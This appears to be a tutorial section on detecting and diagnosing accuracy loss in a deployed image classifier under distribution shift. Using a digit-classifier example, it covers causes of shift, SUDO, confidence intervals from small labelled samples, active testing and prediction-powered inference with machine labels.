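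Averaging over the whole period since deployment can also hide a recent drop in accuracy. Suppose the digit classifier has an 8% error rate on 10,000 images, and the rate then jumps to 26%. The average does not pass 13% until about 3,850 more images have arrived. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) names fast detection as a goal alongside few false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers a test for changes that begin at an unknown time, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in error.

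## Finding the cause of an alarm and confirming it with a few labels

The digit classifier's 92% accuracy on held-out images already reflects any overfitting to its 500 training images, so an accuracy estimate of 62% doesn't show that the classifier overfitted. The small training set may still be part of the problem, but other causes produce the same low scores and need different fixes.

### Five possible causes

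| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Too few training images | Models trained on more of the source images disagree less on the target images |
| A feature peculiar to the source | Predictions change when the owner alters that feature, such as the background, in source images |
| A broken data pipeline | Source images lose accuracy when the owner sends them through the new pipeline |
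| Changed class proportions | Source and target look alike once the owner resamples the source images to the new proportions |
| Inputs of unknown classes | A group of images lies far from all the training images, and a person recognises them as something else |

The easiest check is to look at about fifty of the new images. Inverted colours, cropped digits and stray letters are obvious to a person. Subtler faults may not be, and it may be impossible to find them from the inputs alone. In Leest and colleagues' churn experiment, the pipeline's logs were the only way to distinguish a failed matching step from a real change in behaviour.

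With digits, the owner can test the equipment by printing the 200 held-out images and scanning them with the new scanner. These images have labels, so the owner can measure the classifier's accuracy on the new scans. If accuracy falls from 92% to 65%, the scanner explains most of the problem. If it stays near 92%, the writers are a more likely cause.

A change in class proportions is harder to recognise, because a new scanner can also make a classifier predict one class more often. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a procedure for separating the two without labels:

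1. Compare the classifier's outputs on source and target images, and separately compare general image features from a network trained without labels.
2. If either comparison finds a difference, estimate the class proportions in the target and resample the source images to match them.
3. Repeat the comparisons. If the features no longer differ, the class proportions explain the shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. The proportions have changed too if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do.

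The procedure needs both comparisons because each misses some shifts. On chest X-rays, comparing the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of female patients, while comparing image features missed more than half of the changes in class proportions. Across X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the procedure correctly identified 95% of changes in class proportions and 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 target images. With 500 images, it identified 89% of changes in scanner or image source.

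These tests used at least 1,000 reference images, but the digit classifier's owner has only 200. The procedure also has only three possible verdicts, none of which covers unknown classes or concept shift. If the classifier misclassifies European 1s as 7s, the estimated share of 7s rises, the resampled source images contain more 7s, and the outputs match again. The procedure would then wrongly report a change in class proportions. Correcting for changed proportions when the images themselves have changed can make a classifier's calibration much worse.

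### Retraining on 125, 250 and 500 images

To find out whether the shortage of training images matters, the owner can make it worse on purpose. They draw random subsets of 125 and 250 images with the same class proportions as the full set, and train two models from different random starts on each subset and on all 500 images. All the models should get the same number of training steps, so that the smaller sets don't also mean shorter training. A single subset of 125 may be unusual, so it is worth repeating the exercise with several. Suppose the average disagreement rates are:

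| Training images | Disagreement on held-out source images | Disagreement on target images |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 27% | 63% |
| 250 | 17% | 55% |
| 500 | 10% | 46% |

Disagreement on the target falls by 8 or 9 points each time the training set doubles, which suggests that a shortage of data is part of the problem, but also that adding images from the same source would be a slow remedy. If another doubling removed 9 points, two models trained on 1,000 images would still disagree on 37% of the target, and by the disagreement bound their average error would be more than 18%.

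If disagreement had fallen on the source but stayed at 46% on the target, more source images would probably not help. They would reduce disagreement about features of American handwriting that have little to do with the new digits, so the owner would do better to collect images like the new ones.

Error can also rise when disagreement falls, because the models may be converging on the same wrong rule. Suppose that with 125 training images, which include only a dozen or so 7s, half of the models read a European 1 as a 1 and half read it as a 7. Two random models then disagree on half of the 200 European 1s, and the models' average error on these images is 50%. Suppose that with 500 training images, every model learns that a long upstroke means 7. Disagreement on the European 1s drops to zero and the error rises to 100%. Over the whole batch of 2,000, this lowers the disagreement rate by 5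 percentage points and raises the average error by the same amount.

### Flawed training data and broken shortcuts

The quality of the training data also affects how well the scores work. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions*, tested this by damaging the training images of CIFAR-10 in three ways. They estimated accuracy from confidence and from agreement among ten models, using the same thresholding rule for both. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points on STL10, whose photographs are quite unlike those in CIFAR-10. For the last column, they also gave random labels to 2% of the training images to make the ten models more diverse.

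| Training data | Confidence | Agreement | Agreement, more diverse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 14.88 | 4.20 | 1.15 |
| Blurred, with added noise | 10.10 | 5.28 | 2.19 |
| A fifth of two classes missing | 13.29 | 4.51 | 2.36 |
| 5% of labels wrong | 18.02 | 7.09 | 6.01 |

Agreement was the better score in every row, and making the models more diverse improved it further. Wrong labels did the most harm. Blurring the images or removing some of them made the confidence estimates slightly better, possibly because the networks could rely less on simple features. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the source, all three kinds of damage made both estimates worse. Only 4% of the 50,000 training images were removed, so these results don't show what happens with a training set of 500.

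In a second experiment, which bears more directly on shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues attached a handwritten digit to each training photograph, so that a network could learn the class from either. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the estimates were almost perfect on new photographs with matching digits. On photographs with random digits, they were off by 79 points for confidence and 85 for agreement, because the networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph, and their predictions were confident and unanimous. Even when 5% of the training images broke the pattern, agreement was off by 12.6 points on the images with random digits, compared with 3.5 for confidence. Agreement therefore had the largest error when the shortcut failed, although it had given the best estimates on damaged data.

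The owner should test suspected shortcuts by altering source images. If digits from one source all have thick strokes, the owner can thin the strokes in the 200 held-out images and measure accuracy again. The labels are still valid, so the result doesn't depend on any reliability score. The method only works for shortcuts that somebody thinks of.

### Locating unreliable predictions with SUDO

*SUDO* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for groups of unreliable predictions by trying out different labels on the target data. Suppose a classifier gives each photograph of a skin lesion a probability of being malignant. The method takes a group of target images with similar probabilities, say between 0.2 and 0.3, and temporarily labels them all benign. It adds an equal number of training images known to be malignant, trains a new classifier to separate the two groups, and tests it on labelled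 held-out images. It then repeats these steps with the same target images labelled malignant and training images known to be benign.

If nearly all the target images in the group are benign, the first new classifier is trained on mostly correct labels and does well on the held-out images, while the second does badly. If the group is a mixture, the two perform about equally. The difference between their scores is called the pseudo-label discrepancy (SUDO), and a value near zero indicates that the predictions for that group are unreliable.

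Kiyasseh and colleagues tried this with two skin-lesion classifiers whose AUC had dropped from 0.88 to 0.56 and from 0.92 to 0.67 on a more diverse collection of 656 images. Across ten probability intervals, the correlation between SUDO and the true share of malignant images had a magnitude of 0.84 for one classifier and 0.76 for the other. The magnitude was 0.79 for images of cancer tissue from a new hospital. SUDO also still worked when they overtrained a classifier of product reviews to make it overconfident.

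SUDO rates groups of predictions, not single ones, and it needs accurate held-out labels. When Kiyasseh and colleagues reversed half of these labels in a simulation, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. SUDO can also fail when the inputs within each class change, as with the European 1s. A new classifier trained to label them as 7s will do well on held-out American 7s, because the two look alike. One trained to label them as 1s will misclassify the American 7s, so SUDO would support the wrong label. It may still help the owner find mixed groups, such as smudged digits, and decide which images a person should check first.

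### Labelling 100 images

By this point, getting some labels is usually quicker. The owner draws 100 of the 2,000 target images at random, and a person labels them without seeing the classifier's predictions. The classifier is right on 58.

A common way to put a range around such a result is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n images, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

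For p = 0.58 and n = 100, the interval runs from 48% to 67%, well below both the source accuracy of 92% and the 87% the owner was willing to accept. If the classifier were still right 92% of the time, the chance of 58 or fewer correct predictions in 100 would be less than one in a billion billion.

The labels also settle much of the disagreement among the earlier estimates:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Within 48% to 67%? |
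|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | No |
| DoC | 81% | No |
| ATC | 62% | Yes |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 58% | Yes |
| Disagreement taken as error | 54% | Yes |

The perfect score for agreement-on-the-line is partly luck, since an interval 19 points wide is too wide to rank the last three methods. Success on this batch also doesn't show that a method will work on the next one. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Kechadi, 2026) measured how well three such models agreed with local labels at three institutions, using more than 345,000 predictions. The models gave no confidence scores, and Kechadi concludes that each site must check agreement for itself, separately for each way of prompting the model. One of the study's methods for small samples produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 87.0% of the time.

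The errors can also reveal the cause. Suppose that, of the 100 images, the classifier gets 48 of the 62 above the ATC threshold right and 10 of the 38 below it. If 10 of the 14 errors above the threshold are 1s with long upstrokes that the classifier read as 7s, the owner has found the European handwriting. The labeller needs to know how the new writers form their digits. An American labeller might also read those 10 images as 7s and report an accuracy of 68% instead of 58%.

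**Showing that a classifier is accurate takes more labels than showing that it is failing.** Suppose the owner had labelled only 30 images and the classifier had got them all right. A classifier with an error rate of 9.5% would still do this 5% of the time (0.905³⁰), so the result cannot rule out an error rate of almost 10%. Ruling out 5% would take 59 correct predictions in a row. But a classifier that is 92% accurate will usually make some mistakes, so the owner would need about 245 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is above 87%.

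### Choosing which images to label

Labelling only images with low scores finds errors quickly, because most of the errors are there, but it gives the wrong accuracy. The owner would measure about 26% (10 right in 38) by labelling only images below the ATC threshold, and 77% by labelling only images above it, when the accuracy over all the images is 58%.

Active testing corrects for this. The owner may favour some images as long as every image has a known chance of selection, and then gives less weight to the favoured ones. Suppose each image below the threshold is three times as likely to be picked as each image above it. Of 100 labels, about 65 then go to low-scoring images, with 48 errors, and 35 to the others, with 8 errors. The raw error rate is 56%. Under random selection the low-scoring images would have come up only 0.59 times as often, and the others 1.76 times as often. The corrected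 error rate is

(48 × 0.59 + 8 × 1.76) / 100 = 42%,

which again gives an accuracy of 58%.

The exact weights, from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), also allow for the fact that the pool shrinks as the owner labels images. For N images and M labels, the weight of the m-th labelled image is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the owner picked it. With random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

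Weighting removes the bias, but active testing is only worthwhile if it also makes the estimate more precise. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) suggest picking images in proportion to their expected loss, as predicted by a second model. They tested this on networks trained on 250 images. When they used the network's own uncertainty instead of a second model, active testing beat random selection for one type of network but did worse than random selection for an ordinary one trained on pictures of clothing. For that network, a random forest worked best as the second model, apparently because its mistakes differed from the network's. With full-sized training sets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on the easier image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

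Later results are less impressive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports an average saving of 22.9% in expert labels. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), by Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, random selection beat ordinary active testing on both image collections, probably because the second model predicted the losses poorly.

The digit classifier's owner would gain little from weighting the choice of images to label. If they know only which side of the threshold each image is on, picking images in proportion to the two sides' error rates (74% and 23%) gives exactly the same precision as picking at random. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues recommend a rule equivalent to using the square roots of the error rates instead, but this would save only about 14% of the labels. For a first check, 100 random images are simpler and leave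 less room for mistakes.

### Adding machine labels

A strong general-purpose model could label all 2,000 images cheaply, but its labels will contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to measure and remove the effect of these errors:

estimated accuracy = accuracy by machine labels on the other images + (accuracy by human labels − accuracy by machine labels on the images with both).

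Suppose the general model's labels match the classifier's predictions on 65% of the 1,900 images without human labels. On the 100 images with human labels, the general model's labels match 63 predictions and the human labels match 58. The general model's labels overestimate accuracy by about 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 65 − 5 = 60%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are, as long as the human-labelled images are a random sample of the target. If the general model also reads European 1s as 7s, the correction based on the human labels accounts for this error. FRAP also compares a classifier with a general model, but it has no such correction because it uses no target labels.

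The benefit is a narrower margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for right-or-wrong outcomes. It depends mainly on how often the human and machine labels lead to different verdicts about the classifier. If they do so for 13 of the 100 images, the variance is

0.65 × 0.35 / 1,900 + (0.13 − 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0014,

and the 95% margin is 7.3 points, compared with 9.7 points for the human labels alone. Reaching the same margin with human labels only would take about 175 of them.

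A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the machine labels' contribution by a factor λ, which is smaller when they are less informative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the rule of thumb that PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the human and machine verdicts. In the example R² is 0.54, so the owner would need roughly half as many human labels.

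PPI++ is guaranteed to do at least as well as human labels alone only when the sample is large. With few labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable, and the resulting error can outweigh the benefit of using predictions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ does better than human labels alone only if the correlation between the predictions and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.10 for 100. The paper also shows that using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the mean tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the labels into two halves avoids this but raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 100.

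The accuracy of machine labels depends on the task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two AI answers people would prefer and matched the human choice 68.34% of the time. Such labels are far too inaccurate to use uncorrected, though they may still reduce the margin of error.

For images, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined active testing with machine labels from CLIP, the same general model that FRAP uses. With up to 500 human labels, the combination estimated a classifier's average loss on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet more precisely than random selection or ordinary active testing did, except that giving the machine labels full weight on Tiny-ImageNet did no better than random selection. The tests measured a loss based on the predicted probabilities, so the gains for accuracy may differ.

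The same idea can speed up continuous monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tested a monitor that received 1 human-labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step while the images gradually became noisier. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with machine labels and step 800 without them, so machine labels reduced the number of human labels needed after the crossing from about 200 to 160. A method with no human labels never raised the alarm. In a similar test on a question-answering model, stronger labelling models gave earlier alarms, at step 450 on average for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for a small open model.

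### What to do about the result

The labelled sample justifies withdrawing the digit classifier from all the new images, including those above the ATC threshold. The classifier got only 48 of the 62 labelled images above the threshold right, and the 95% interval for its accuracy on that group, 66% to 86%, is below the acceptable 87%. If most confident errors are 1s that the classifier reads as 7s, it might be enough for a person to check every predicted 7 and leave the other confident predictions to the classifier. The owner would need to label a new random sample of those other predictions before relying on this, because they would have chosen the restriction using the first sample, which will therefore overstate how well it works.

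Other results call for other actions:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole interval lies above the acceptable accuracy | Keep the classifier, even if the inputs have clearly changed |
| The interval includes the acceptable accuracy | Label more random images, and have people check important predictions in the meantime |
| The pipeline is broken | Repair it and run the same classifier again |
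| Only the class proportions have changed | Recalibrate the classifier for the new proportions |
| Disagreement falls as the training set grows | Collect more training images, preferably from the target |
| The classifier relies on a shortcut | Collect images that break the pattern, or remove the feature, and retrain |
| Some inputs belong to unknown classes | Send them to a person, or add the classes and retrain |

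*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* points out that a harmless shift, in the first row, requires no retraining or expert intervention. Recalibration, in the fourth row, may not restore the old accuracy or F1 score, because both depend on the class proportions (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023).

If the owner retrains the classifier, the 100 labelled target images are valuable training data, especially the 42 that it got wrong. But after training on them, the owner can no longer use them to measure the new classifier's accuracy on the target. Before retraining, the owner should therefore set aside time to label another random sample of target images.
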